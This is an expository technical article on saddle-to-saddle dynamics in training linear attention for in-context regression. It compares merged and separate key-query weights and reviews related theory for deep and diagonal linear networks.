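# Saddle-to-saddle dynamics and stagewise learning in linear attention

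## The task, the model and the meaning of a saddle

Saddle-to-saddle dynamics is a pattern in the training of neural networks. The loss, which measures a network's error, stays almost level for a long time, drops suddenly and levels off again at a lower value, and this cycle may repeat several times. Theorists worked out the pattern in deep linear networks, the simplest networks with more than one layer of weights. They have since found it in attention, which transformers, the networks behind current language models, use to combine information from different places in a text. This section considers linear attention, which is self-attention without the softmax function, trained to do linear regression on examples in its prompt. Its loss drops either once or several times, depending on how the designer parameterizes its weights.

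In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to carry out a new task from examples in its prompt. The model's weights do not change during this, so training must already have built into them a procedure for using the examples.

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) used linear attention on regression prompts as a test case for in-context learning, and much of the later theoretical work uses the same setup. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how this ability develops in the model during training.

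### The regression task

A prompt contains N example pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), and one further input, the query x_q. Each x is a vector of D numbers. A hidden vector w, also of D numbers, determines each output by the rule y_n = wᵀx_n, which multiplies matching entries of w and x_n and adds up the products. The correct answer to the query is y_q = wᵀx_q, and there is no noise.

All the inputs, the query included, come independently from N(0, Λ), a normal distribution centred on zero. Its D×D covariance matrix Λ records how widely each entry of x varies and how far the entries vary together. The vector w comes from N(0, I), so its entries are independent with variance one, and every prompt has a fresh w. Training minimises

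L = E(y_q − ŷ_q)²,

the average over prompts of the squared gap between the right answer and the prediction ŷ_q. A model that always predicts zero has a loss of tr(Λ), the sum of the variances of the entries of x. Training from very small weights starts at about this value.

The task tests in-context learning because each prompt has a new w. Zhang and colleagues point out that memorising any particular w does little to lower the loss. But the covariance Λ is the same in every prompt, so training can store information about it in the weights.

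Suppose a prompt with D = 2 and N = 2 contains the pairs x₁ = (1, 0) with y₁ = 2, and x₂ = (0, 1) with y₂ = −1. The hidden rule is then w = (2, −1), and for the query x_q = (1.1, 0.9) the right answer is 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3.

### One head of linear attention

The prompt enters the model as a matrix X with D + 1 rows and N + 1 columns. Column n holds x_n with y_n beneath it. The last column holds x_q with a zero beneath it in place of the missing answer.

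Ordinary self-attention scores every column against every other and passes the scores through the softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. Linear attention uses the raw scores, divided by N. A single head, with value, key and query matrices W_V, W_K and W_Q, adds to X the matrix

(1/N) W_V X Xᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q X,

and a layer with H heads adds H such matrices. The prediction ŷ_q is the bottom right entry of the result, where the zero stood.

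Most of the weights never touch that entry. The last column of X is x_q followed by a zero, so only the first D columns of the product W_KᵀW_Q matter: a D×D block U and a row bᵀ beneath it. On the value side only the bottom row of W_V matters, which consists of D numbers aᵀ and a single number v. Between the two stands XXᵀ/N, which contains three kinds of average over the prompt:

- the in-context covariance Λ̂, the average of x_n x_nᵀ, together with a small term x_q x_qᵀ/N from the query;
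- the vector β, the average of y_n x_n;
- the average of y_n², which equals wᵀΛ̂w.

Multiplying out gives four terms for each head:

aᵀ(Λ̂ + x_q x_qᵀ/N)U x_q + v βᵀU x_q + aᵀβ bᵀx_q + v (wᵀΛ̂w) bᵀx_q.

Zhang and colleagues start a and b at zero, as several earlier papers had done, because the model can reach its lowest possible loss without them. Only the second term then survives, and the prediction becomes a sum over heads:

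ŷ_q = Σ_i v_i βᵀ U_i x_q.

If a and b start at zero, they stay at zero throughout training, so the reduction remains valid. This follows from the symmetry of w's distribution about zero. Since y_n = wᵀx_n, the vector β equals Λ̂w. While a and b are zero, the right answer y_q and the reduced prediction ŷ_q are therefore both linear in w, and so is the error y_q − ŷ_q. The gradient for a is the average of this error times a quantity that does not depend on w, so it is zero because w has mean zero. The gradient for b is the average of the error times v(wᵀΛ̂w)x_q, which is quadratic in w. This product is cubic in w, so its average is also zero, because the third moments of a normal distribution centred on zero vanish.

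The proof applies only to the loss averaged over all possible prompts, and it requires the first and third moments of the distribution of w to be zero. It also covers only training that starts at exactly zero, and does not show what happens when a and b start at small random values.

The remaining value weight v is a single number rather than a matrix. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), a study of how the choice of optimiser affects what networks learn first, attributes this to the loss, which depends on one scalar entry of the output. Because a scalar commutes with the matrices that describe the data, the training equations stay compact.

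In the example prompt, β is half of 2·(1, 0) − 1·(0, 1), or (1, −0.5). Then βᵀx_q = 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65, half the right answer. A model in which the heads' matrices v_i U_i add up to twice the identity would return the right answer, 1.3. The factor of two undoes the in-context covariance, which for these two inputs is half the identity. A trained model's weights are fixed, so it cannot adjust the factor to each prompt. At best, it can undo the covariance of a typical prompt, which for long prompts is close to Λ.

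The vector β is also the direction of the first gradient descent step in ordinary regression on the examples, when w starts at zero and the loss is half the mean squared error. The formula βᵀMx_q, with M a fixed matrix, is therefore the prediction after one gradient step rescaled by M. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) proves that the global minimum for a single layer has this form, where "preconditioned" refers to the rescaling.

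Despite its name, linear attention is a nonlinear function of the prompt. Doubling every number in the prompt multiplies β by four and x_q by two, so the prediction grows eightfold, while the right answer only doubles. Linear attention is also nonlinear in its weights, and this second nonlinearity causes the stages in training.

### Merged and separate weights

The formula leaves open how to train the matrix U_i, and there are two common choices.

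With merged key-query weights, each head has one trained matrix U_i, whose D² entries are all free. The prediction is then a sum of products of two trained factors, v_i and U_i. Most theoretical work on transformers uses this form because it is easier to analyse.

With separate key-query weights, as in transformers in practice, training adjusts the key and query matrices individually. The matrix of a head is then a sum of R products of a key vector and a query vector,

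U_i = k_{i,1} q_{i,1}ᵀ + … + k_{i,R} q_{i,R}ᵀ,

where R is the head rank. The prediction is a sum of terms v_i βᵀk_{i,r} q_{i,r}ᵀx_q, each with three trained factors. All R pairs in a head share its one value weight v_i. The last column of the key matrix, which multiplies the y entries, plays the part of b here, and the same argument about odd moments keeps it at zero.

Neither choice restricts what the model can compute, provided there are enough heads. In both cases the prediction is βᵀMx_q for some D×D matrix M. A single merged head can produce any M. A separate head of rank one can produce only a rank-one matrix, the outer product of two vectors, but D such heads together can produce any M. The separate model needs RH to be at least D to do this, and in practice RH usually equals D. For D = 4, one merged head has 17 trained numbers in the reduced formula, while four separate rank-one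 heads have 36 and can represent the same functions in more ways.

### Gradient flow, saddles and plateaus

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps against the gradient of the loss. Gradient flow is its limit for a very small learning rate, where the steps merge into a smooth motion. For any weight W in the model,

τ dW/dt = −½ ∂L/∂W,

with a time constant τ that sets the pace. A fixed point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero, so that a model placed exactly there would never move. Many settings can compute the same function (doubling v_i and halving U_i changes nothing in the prediction), and it is often convenient to count all fixed points that compute one function as a single fixed point in function space.

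Some fixed points are minima. A saddle is a fixed point from which the loss can still fall in some direction, as a mountain pass is level at its top but slopes down to a valley on either side. The smallest example is the merged model with one head, D = 1, inputs of variance one and very long prompts, which has two trained numbers, v and u, and the loss (1 − vu)². The point v = u = 0 is a saddle. The gradient vanishes there because the derivative with respect to each number contains the other as a factor, and the loss of 1 falls to 0.980 at v = u = 0.1 but rises to 1.020 at v = 0.1, u = −0.1.

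Near a saddle the gradient is small, so training is slow and the loss curve plateaus. Smaller initial weights lengthen the plateau but don't change how steeply the loss then drops. Under gradient flow from v = u = 0.01, the loss takes about 3.5τ to fall from 1 to 0.81, and another 2.2τ to fall from there to 0.01. From v = u = 0.001, the first fall takes 5.8τ and the second still takes 2.2τ.

*Focus and Dilution* (2026), a theoretical study of attention trained from small weights, describes this pattern more generally: the weights stay near one simple structure for a long time, then leave abruptly in a new direction. Close to a saddle, linear equations approximate the motion well for a time of order log(1/ε), where ε is the size of the initial departure from the saddle. The toy example has the same logarithmic dependence, since making the starting value ten times smaller adds τ ln 10, or about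 2.3τ.

Saddle-to-saddle dynamics is a sequence of plateaus in the loss, each followed by a rapid drop. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) describes the weights as escaping from one saddle during a plateau and approaching another fixed point during the drop. If that point is also a saddle, a new plateau begins. The paper also notes that changing only the initialisation can make the same architectures learn smoothly, with the loss decaying exponentially. The stages therefore depend on the initialisation as well as the architecture.

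A staircase in a loss curve is also weak evidence about mechanism on its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, warns that sharp changes in the total loss can arise from components that each change gradually. It adds that the link between saddle-to-saddle dynamics and the specialisation of attention heads in realistic transformers is not yet fully established. In linear attention, however, researchers can write down the saddles and compare the weights with them directly.

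### Principal component regression

The function that a half-trained model computes on a plateau depends on the shape of the input distribution. For example, when D = 2, the inputs might form a long, thin cloud along the diagonal of the plane, where each entry has variance 0.5 and the covariance between the two is 0.4. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Λ, also called principal components, are directions that Λ scales without turning, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the inputs along its eigenvector. Here e₁ = (1, 1)/√2 runs along the cloud with eigenvalue λ₁ = 0.9, and e₂ = (1, −1)/√2 runs across it with λ₂ = 0.1.

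Principal component regression is linear regression that uses only the projections of x on the leading eigenvectors. In the earlier example, the rule is w = (2, −1) and the query is (1.1, 0.9). The query extends 1.41 along e₁ and 0.14 along e₂, and the rule has coefficients 0.71 and 2.12 in these directions. The first direction contributes 1.0 to the correct answer and the second contributes 0.3, for a total of 1.3. With enough examples in the prompt to determine the first coefficient, regression on one component returns 1.0. Its average squared error over all rules and queries is 0.1, compared with 1.0 for a model that always answers zero. Using the first direction alone removes nine tenths of the loss because most of the variation in x lies along it.

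One separate rank-one head can carry out this regression. If v k qᵀ equals e₁e₁ᵀ/λ₁, then for long prompts, where β is close to Λw, the prediction is close to (wᵀe₁)(e₁ᵀx_q), the contribution of the first component alone. The textbook version of the method computes the components from each dataset. In linear attention, training on many prompts fixes the eigenvectors of Λ in the weights, and only the coefficients come from the prompt.

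### Same functions, different paths

Earlier theory dealt mainly with the end of training. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that gradient flow on a linear attention layer with merged weights reaches a global minimum from a suitable starting point. Zhang and colleagues find that merged and separate weights lead to the same final solution by different routes. From small weights, the merged model has one abrupt drop in loss, while the separate model can have as many as D, with principal component regressions of growing size along the way.

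Not every comparison has found such a gap. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) trained linear attention with merged and with separate weights. When data were scarce, it reported similar training dynamics for both, though separate weights ended with a lower error on new tasks. With plentiful data, separate weights converged slightly faster but the two otherwise performed almost alike, which the study used to justify merging. The two findings need not conflict, because the stages depend on small initial weights. In the simulations of Zhang and colleagues, both models lose their plateaus when the weights start large. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) still uses a merged matrix, but acknowledges that the choice can produce markedly different learning trajectories.

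The merged and separate models are trained on the same task with the same loss, and they can express the same set of functions. They differ only in whether each term of the prediction has two or three trained factors, yet they learn the same function along different paths.

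## Stages in linear networks and the first results for attention (2014 to 2024)

A deep linear network passes its input through several weight matrices with no nonlinear step in between. It can compute only linear functions, so the extra matrices don't expand what it can represent, but they change how it learns. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations for two matrices and found that the error plateaus for long periods and then drops rapidly. The paper appeared at a conference in 2014, and later theory of stagewise learning builds on its central equation, in which two trained numbers are multiplied together.

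### One sigmoid for each mode

The network has weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and predicts ŷ = W₂W₁x, where the output may have several entries. Suppose that the inputs are white, meaning that their covariance is the identity, and let C be the average of yxᵀ, which records how strongly each output varies with each input. Gradient flow on the mean squared error then gives

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁),  τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ.

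The singular value decomposition splits C into a sum of modes. Each mode pairs one direction among the inputs with one direction among the outputs, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two vary together. Saxe and colleagues choose initial weights that give every mode its own direction in the hidden layer. The modes then never interact, and two numbers describe each of them: p₁, the weight from the input direction into the hidden layer, and p₂, the weight from there to the output direction. These obey

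τ dp₁/dt = p₂(s − p₁p₂),  τ dp₂/dt = p₁(s − p₁p₂).

The difference p₁² − p₂² never changes, because both squares grow at the same rate. If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and theorists call such weights balanced. The strength that the network has learned for the mode is a = p₁p₂. By the product rule its rate of change is (p₁² + p₂²)(s − a)/τ, and for balanced weights this becomes

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

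The solution is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that leaves zero slowly, climbs steeply and levels off at s:

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a(0) − 1)e^(−2st/τ)).

While a is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, so it takes roughly τ ln(1/a(0))/(2s) to become noticeable. For two modes with s = 3 and s = 1, both starting from a(0) = 0.0001, this estimate gives 1.5τ and 4.6τ. The exact formula shows that the modes reach half their final values at 1.7τ and 4.6τ. The loss in the table is the sum of (s − a)² over the two modes.

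| Time | a, mode with s = 3 | a, mode with s = 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 10.0 |
| 1.0τ | 0.04 | 0.0007 | 9.8 |
| 1.7τ | 1.5 | 0.003 | 3.2 |
| 2.8τ | 3.0 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| 4.6τ | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7.0τ | 3.0 | 0.99 | below 0.001 |

When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one has reached only 0.003. This timescale separation depends on a clear gap between the strengths. From any small starting value, a mode of strength s takes τ ln(81)/(2s) to climb from 0.1s to 0.9s, or 0.7τ for s = 3 and 2.2τ for s = 1. If the strengths were 1.1 and 1, the modes would be half learned at 4.2τ and 4.6τ. Each climb would last about 2τ, so the two would overlap and the loss would show a single drop.

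Each mode can be absent or complete, so the example has four fixed points in function space, with losses of 10, 9, 1 and 0. The three with a positive loss are saddles, because an absent mode can still grow. Training starts near the saddle with loss 10 and passes close to the one where only the strong mode is present (loss 1), but never comes near the one where only the weak mode is present (loss 9).

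The derivation requires the modes to stay separate, but random initial weights mix them. Saxe and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a network with 32 hidden units on artificial data with a tree-like structure. From small random weights, the simulated strengths followed the sigmoids reasonably well, though competition between modes delayed them somewhat. A network with a nonlinear hidden layer behaved similarly on this task, but Saxe and colleagues warned that the resemblance probably depends on the problem.

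### Why a third factor lengthens the wait

With n matrices in a row, n numbers multiply to give the strength of a mode. If they all start at the same small value ε and so share a common value p, the strength is pⁿ and each number obeys

τ dp/dt = pⁿ⁻¹(s − pⁿ).

Near zero the bracket is almost constant. Writing c for this constant, two factors give τ dp/dt = cp. The solution p = εe^(ct/τ) reaches a size of about one after a time

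(τ/c) ln(1/ε).

Three factors give τ dp/dt = cp², with the solution p = ε/(1 − cεt/τ). This formula becomes infinite at

t = τ/(cε).

The actual p stops growing when p³ reaches s, but the time at which the formula diverges is a good estimate of when p escapes from zero.

For ε = 0.01 and c = 1, the wait is 4.6τ with two factors and 100τ with three. The two-factor case is the weak mode from the table, since p = 0.01 means a = 0.0001. The three-factor plateau is also flatter and ends more abruptly. Halfway through the wait, p has only doubled to 0.02, and it takes until 90τ to reach 0.1. Reducing ε to 0.001 adds only 2.3τ to the two-factor wait but lengthens the three-factor wait from 100τ to 1,000τ.

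Chance differences between initial weights also matter more with three factors than with two. With three, doubling the initial product shortens the wait as much as doubling the signal strength c. A product that starts from 0.02 with c = 1 escapes after 50τ, and so does one that starts from 0.01 with c = 2. With two factors, doubling the initial product shortens the wait from 4.6τ to 3.9τ, while doubling c shortens it to 2.3τ.

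The difference comes from the Hessian of the loss at zero, the matrix of second derivatives that describes its curvature. With two factors the loss is (s − p₁p₂)² = s² − 2sp₁p₂ + p₁²p₂², and the middle term curves downwards along p₁ = p₂. The Hessian has eigenvalues 2s and −2s, and the negative one causes the exponential escape. With three factors the corresponding term is −2sp₁p₂p₃. Its second derivatives are either zero or contain one of the weights, so they all vanish when every weight is zero. The Hessian is then the zero matrix and the loss decreases only at third order, so a linear approximation of the motion predicts that the weights stay where they are.

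In linear attention, each term of a merged head multiplies two trained factors, and each term of a separate head multiplies three.

### Deep linear networks: the first step of a staircase

The sigmoid solution assumes carefully arranged initial weights. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) studies training from random initial weights. It considers a network with L weight matrices and any smooth convex cost for which predicting zero is not optimal. The initial weights are independent normal random numbers multiplied by a scale α, and the theory describes the limit as α goes to zero.

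The main theorem of Jacot and colleagues describes how the network first escapes the origin. It assumes that the gradient of the cost with respect to the overall matrix, taken at zero, has a single largest singular value, so that one direction grows faster than all others. Then, as α shrinks, the network leaves the origin along the path that a network with one unit per hidden layer would take, up to a rotation of the hidden units. This path leads to a point where every weight matrix has rank one. If the network is wide enough, this point either minimises the cost or is another saddle. They proved the result with probability one for two or three matrices, but only with probability at least one half for deeper networks, because they could not rule out that training gets stuck at the origin or at a saddle connected to it.

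As in the hand calculation, the escape takes time of order ln(1/α) for two matrices and α^−(L−2) for L > 2 matrices, which is 1/α for three.

Jacot and colleagues conjecture that this pattern repeats, with training passing a series of saddles of increasing rank until it reaches a minimum. They trained a network with four matrices and hidden layers of 100 units to fill in the missing entries of a 10×10 matrix of rank three, and the loss showed the three plateaus that the conjecture predicts. A proof would have to overcome two difficulties. The random start ensures that the weights leave the origin in a typical direction, but nothing guarantees that they approach the next saddle from a typical direction. With more than two matrices, the later saddles also differ in shape from the origin, because the loss there curves upward in some directions and has zero curvature in the directions that lead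 down.

The same paper explains why large initial weights remove the plateaus. Suppose the initial weights have variance 1/(width)^γ, where the width is the number of units in each hidden layer. In wide networks with γ below one, training starts very close to a global minimum and far from every saddle, so the loss decays smoothly. With γ above one, training starts close to a saddle and far from any minimum.

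The scale of the initial weights also affects which solution training finds. In a further experiment, networks had to recover a 30×30 rank-one matrix from a fifth of its entries. Networks with small initial weights brought the error on the hidden entries close to zero. Those with large initial weights fitted matrices of almost full rank and did no better on the hidden entries than guessing zero everywhere.

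### Diagonal linear networks: the whole path

A proof of every stage exists for a simpler model, the diagonal linear network, which is linear regression with each coefficient written as a product p_i r_i of two trained numbers. No coefficient shares its weights with another, so the directions that training can switch on are the coordinates. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) relates this case to the previous one by noting that stagewise learning favours few nonzero coefficients in diagonal networks and low rank in fully connected ones.

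Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, determined all the saddles that training visits and when it leaves each one. Each saddle is the best regression that uses only a certain set of coefficients, with the others at zero. As the initial scale α goes to zero, and with time measured in units of ln(1/α), the path of the coefficients converges to a piecewise constant path that stays at one saddle and then jumps to the next. It ends at the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients (or at the least-squares solution, if no exact fit exists). The theorem holds under a mild condition on the inputs, which is satisfied with probability one for data from a continuous distribution.

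A running total of the gradients for each coefficient determines the order of the jumps. Near zero, a product of two factors grows or shrinks exponentially at a rate that the gradient sets, so its size depends on the sum of the gradients so far. In rescaled time, a coefficient stays at zero while its total is between −1 and 1. It can become positive when the total reaches 1 and negative when it reaches −1.

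Under this rule, a coefficient can become active and then return to zero. In an example from the paper with two correlated inputs, the true coefficients are −0.2 and 2. Training jumps from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0), then to (0, 1.6), and finally to (−0.2, 2). The first coefficient initially has the wrong sign because its input partly substitutes for the other one. Once the second coefficient is active, a negative first coefficient would fit better, but its running total is still at 1 and must fall to −1 before the coefficient can become negative. In the meantime, the coefficient returns to zero. The number of active coefficients therefore need not rise at every step, although the loss always falls.

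Pesme and Flammarion also show that the stages in their model cannot always be predicted by the common shortcut of following the steepest downward curvature from each saddle to the next. This rule can give the wrong sequence because it leaves out the totals that built up on earlier plateaus. Their result does not refute the conjecture for fully connected networks, but it is a reason for caution about extending a proof from the first saddle to the later ones. When the inputs are nearly uncorrelated and the true coefficients differ clearly in size, these complications disappear and the model learns the coefficients one at a time, from largest to smallest.

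The theorem describes a limit and gives no bound on the error for any particular α. In Pesme and Flammarion's simulations, agreement with the limit worsened quickly after each saddle.

### Linear attention: a sudden drop and a known endpoint

Early work on linear attention focused more on what the trained model computes than on how it learns to do so. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* reports experiments with a single layer trained on prompts of ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs. The optimiser was Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The trained layer closely matched one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. During training, the loss dropped abruptly in a way that depended on the random seed. The paper calls this a phase transition but mentions it only in passing in the main text.

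The paper describes in more detail another jump, in a model that received inputs and outputs as separate tokens and had two attention layers, the first with a softmax. Shortly before the model's performance jumped to that of one gradient step, the first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token. The paper interprets this as the first layer copying tokens to join each input to its output, which allows the second layer to do the regression. Such a jump occurs because one layer depends on another, so it need not have the same cause as a jump in a single layer.

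In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Ruiqi Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that training one merged head converges even though the loss is not convex. Their theorem allows the inputs to vary more in some directions than in others. The trained head predicts almost as well as the best linear rule for each prompt.

The paper also finds that the head makes errors when the inputs of a new prompt have a different covariance from the training inputs, because the trained weights undo only the training covariance. In one dimension, for example, a head trained on long prompts with inputs of variance one returns twice the right answer if the variance doubles. Training on prompts with varying covariances did not fix this in linear attention, but larger nonlinear transformers performed better.

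The loss can decay smoothly, drop once late in training, or fall in steps and still reach the same minimum, so a proof of convergence does not show which of these happens. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, written at about the same time, characterised fixed points but also left out the path between them.

### Discrete stages with diagonal attention weights

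The first proof of stages in attention uses the diagonal structure. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the key, query, value and output matrices of every head are diagonal. (The output matrix maps a head's result back into the main stream of the network.) The model may have many layers and heads and keeps its softmax, but training changes only the attention weights. The model's output then depends on these weights only through the products of matching diagonal entries in the key and query matrices, and in the value and output matrices.

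Every such pair behaves like a mode in a two-layer linear network. If p_i and r_i are the two numbers and g_i is the downhill slope of the loss with respect to their product, gradient flow gives

dp_i/dt = r_i g_i,  dr_i/dt = p_i g_i.

The sum p_i + r_i therefore grows at a rate of g_i times its size. If the weights start at order α, the pair with the largest initial slope becomes active first, after a time of about ln(1/α)/|g_i|, while the others are still negligible. The active pair then settles within a time that does not depend on α, the slopes change, and the wait for the next pair begins.

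The theorem makes this precise in the limit of small α. Each stage consists of a plateau whose length is proportional to ln(1/α) and a much shorter drop. In each stage, at most one head in one layer gains rank, and it gains at most one, either in its key-query product or in its value-output product. The proof requires four conditions:

- The loss function is twice differentiable and the data are bounded.
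- The two numbers in each pair start with different magnitudes, and no two pairs become active at the same moment. (A technical clause covers pairs that return to zero.)
- The point reached at the end of each stage is a strict local minimum as far as the active weights are concerned.
- The drop leads to the same point even if small noise disturbs the weights at its beginning.

The last three conditions depend on how training unfolds, so they cannot be checked from the data in advance. Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested them on a toy problem in which one diagonal head learned to imitate another, using 1,000 random sequences of ten tokens with 50 entries each. They varied the initial scale from 0.1 down to 10⁻³². Some stages were visible at a scale of 0.01, and the curves approached a clear staircase as the scale fell. At the smallest scale, the researchers added noise with a standard deviation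 of 0.05 to the active weights at random times, and training soon brought the weights back. Noise of 0.01 at the start of a drop did not change where the drop ended. These results are evidence that the conditions hold for this problem, but they do not establish that the conditions hold for others.

The theorem gives very little information about linear attention. A softmax head with key-query weights near zero still averages over all the tokens, so its value and output weights can learn from that average at the start. Without the softmax, the head's output is the key-query part multiplied by the value-output part. The slope for each part is zero when the other part is zero, so the predicted wait for every pair is infinite. The theorem then guarantees only that the weights remain near zero for a time equal to any fixed multiple of ln(1/α). This agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which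 products of more than two factors escape after a time that grows as a power of 1/ε. The theorem does not fit a merged head either, because the head's single value weight multiplies every entry of U and the weights no longer come in separate pairs.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also looked for rising rank in standard transformers, with full matrices and default initial weights. The default weights are not small, so they measured the stable rank of the change in each head's key-query and value-output products since the start of training. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with singular values 3 and 1 has rank two but a stable rank of 10/9, or about 1.1, because one direction dominates.

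| Data | Model | Training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small images) | Vision transformer with 6 layers of 8 heads | 500 epochs, with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent |
| ImageNet (larger images) | Standard "Base" vision transformer, 12 heads per layer | 360 epochs with Adam |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia text) | GPT-2, an early language model | 3 epochs with Adam |

In all these runs, the stable rank of the change rose gradually and stayed low compared with that of the initial weights. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the researchers also varied the scale of the initial weights. Smaller initial weights gave a lower final rank and made the step-by-step growth of the eigenvalues in individual heads easier to see.

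The experiments show a bias towards low rank well outside the conditions of the theorem, including with Adam. They are weaker evidence for saddles, because rank can rise gradually without the loss plateauing, and the main measurements average the stable rank over all the heads in a layer, which would blur any steps that happen at different times in different heads.

### The gap in 2024

Diagonal weights make the problem much easier because they fix the possible directions in advance, so training only determines when each one becomes active. A head with unrestricted key and query vectors must also learn the eigenvectors of Λ as it grows, and several heads may start towards the same eigenvector. The weights of fully connected linear networks can rotate, but the proof for these networks covered only the first escape from random weights. Linear attention is also not such a network, because its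 prediction is nonlinear in the prompt and the key-query pairs within a separate head share a value weight.

Experiments were ahead of theory. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* notes that researchers had by then seen several plateaus in the training of deep ReLU networks, both with and without labels. ReLUs are units that output zero for negative inputs. The paper adds that, as far as its authors knew, all earlier theory of these dynamics in deep nonlinear networks had relied on an equivalence to linear ones. For linear attention in 2024, the endpoint of training was known for one merged head. These results did not describe the path of ordinary gradient descent on several heads with unrestricted weights, or predict how many plateaus it would cross.

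## Merged weights: one plateau and one drop (2025)

Zhang and colleagues studied how linear attention with merged weights trains from small random values, with any number of heads and weight matrices that need not be diagonal. They rewrote the model as a two-layer linear network, so results about such networks also apply to it. The rewritten network has a single mode to learn, so the loss stays on one plateau and then drops once.

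### A linear network with a cubic input

The prediction of merged attention is the sum over heads of v_i βᵀU_i x_q. Each term multiplies every entry of U_i by the matching entry of the D×D matrix βx_qᵀ, adds up the products and scales the total by v_i. If vec denotes stacking the columns of a matrix into one long vector, the term is v_i vec(U_i)ᵀvec(βx_qᵀ). Zhang and colleagues define the feature

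z = vec(βx_qᵀ)

and write the prediction as

ŷ_q = w₂ᵀW₁z.

The vector w₂ contains the H value weights, and row i of the matrix W₁ is vec(U_i)ᵀ. This is a two-layer linear network with D² inputs, H hidden units and one output.

Each entry of z is cubic in the numbers of the prompt, because it multiplies an entry of β, which averages products of an x and a y, by an entry of x_q. In the earlier example, β = (1, −0.5) and x_q = (1.1, 0.9), so z = (1.1, −0.55, 0.9, −0.45). A head with v = 1 and U equal to twice the identity has first-layer weights (2, 0, 0, 2), so it returns the right answer, 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3.

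The model is nonlinear in the prompt only because of the step that computes z, and this step has no trained weights. Attention and the linear network compute the same function from the same weights, so they train identically under any optimiser and from any starting point. Zhang and colleagues trained both with D = 4, N = 31 and eight heads, and the loss curves matched well. They suggest that the equivalence may explain why, in a 2024 experiment by Boix-Adserà and others, fully connected networks failed to learn in context from the raw prompt but succeeded when the input also included XXᵀ, the matrix that contains β.

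In the theory of Saxe and colleagues, the modes of a linear network come from the average product of its outputs and inputs. Here that average is E(y_q zᵀ), which has only one row because the output is a single number, and a single row has only one nonzero singular value. Since y_q = wᵀx_q and β = Λ̂w, the average of y_q βx_qᵀ is the average of Λ̂wwᵀx_q x_qᵀ, which is Λ·I·Λ = Λ². The one input direction is therefore vec(Λ²). Its strength is the Frobenius norm of Λ², the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

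‖Λ²‖ = √(λ₁⁴ + … + λ_D⁴).

All D eigenvectors of Λ thus belong to the same mode at the start of training.

### Two fixed points

Let M = Σ_i v_i U_i be the matrix that the whole model applies, and let G be the average of (y_q − ŷ_q)βx_qᵀ, which measures how much of the error the feature could still explain. Gradient flow gives

τ dv_i/dt = ⟨U_i, G⟩,  τ dU_i/dt = v_i G,  G = Λ² − E(Λ̂²)MΛ,

where ⟨U_i, G⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The average of the squared in-context covariance is

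E(Λ̂²) = Λ² + (Λ + tr(Λ)I)Λ/N,

which approaches Λ² as the prompt gets longer.

At a fixed point, v_i G = 0 for every head, so either G is zero or every v_i is zero. If G is zero, then M = E(Λ̂²)⁻¹Λ, and the model is at its global minimum. If every v_i is zero, the model predicts zero and G = Λ², so the first equation also requires ⟨U_i, Λ²⟩ = 0 for every head.

For the second case, Zhang and colleagues list only the point where all weights are zero. But when all value weights are zero, any first-layer weights orthogonal to E(y_q z) also give a stationary point. For Λ = I and D = 2, one example is a head with v = 0 and U = diag(1, −1). All these points compute the zero function, so the count of two is correct in function space. They are also all saddles. Adding a small positive multiple of Λ² to one U_i and a much smaller positive number to its v_i lowers the loss.

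A linear network with several outputs can also plateau at functions of intermediate rank, where it has learned some modes but not others. With one output, the product w₂ᵀW₁ is a single row, so it has rank one whenever it is nonzero. The network therefore escapes only one saddle, the one at the origin. Jacot and colleagues proved this first escape for deep linear networks.

### Why extra heads add no stages

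Eight heads could in principle learn at eight different times, but a conservation law prevents this when the initial weights are small. By the product rule, v_i v_j and ⟨U_i, U_j⟩ both change at the rate (v_j⟨U_i, G⟩ + v_i⟨U_j, G⟩)/τ. Their difference therefore never changes:

v_i v_j − ⟨U_i, U_j⟩ = constant, for every pair of heads i and j.

The constants are close to zero if the weights start close to zero. Setting i = j shows that U_i then stays close in size to v_i. For two different heads, ⟨U_i, U_j⟩ is close to v_i v_j, so once the weights have grown, the cosine of the angle between the two matrices is close to 1 or −1. The key-query matrices are therefore nearly parallel and differ mainly in size and sign.

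The sign of v_i does not affect the prediction, because a head with a negative v_i has a reversed U_i and the two minus signs cancel. Parallel heads grow by the same factor in the same time, so a head that is twice as large as another at the end of the plateau stays twice as large. Adding heads splits the same function into more parts without adding a stage. In the simulation with eight heads, Zhang and colleagues found that the key-query matrices were parallel both on the plateau and after convergence.

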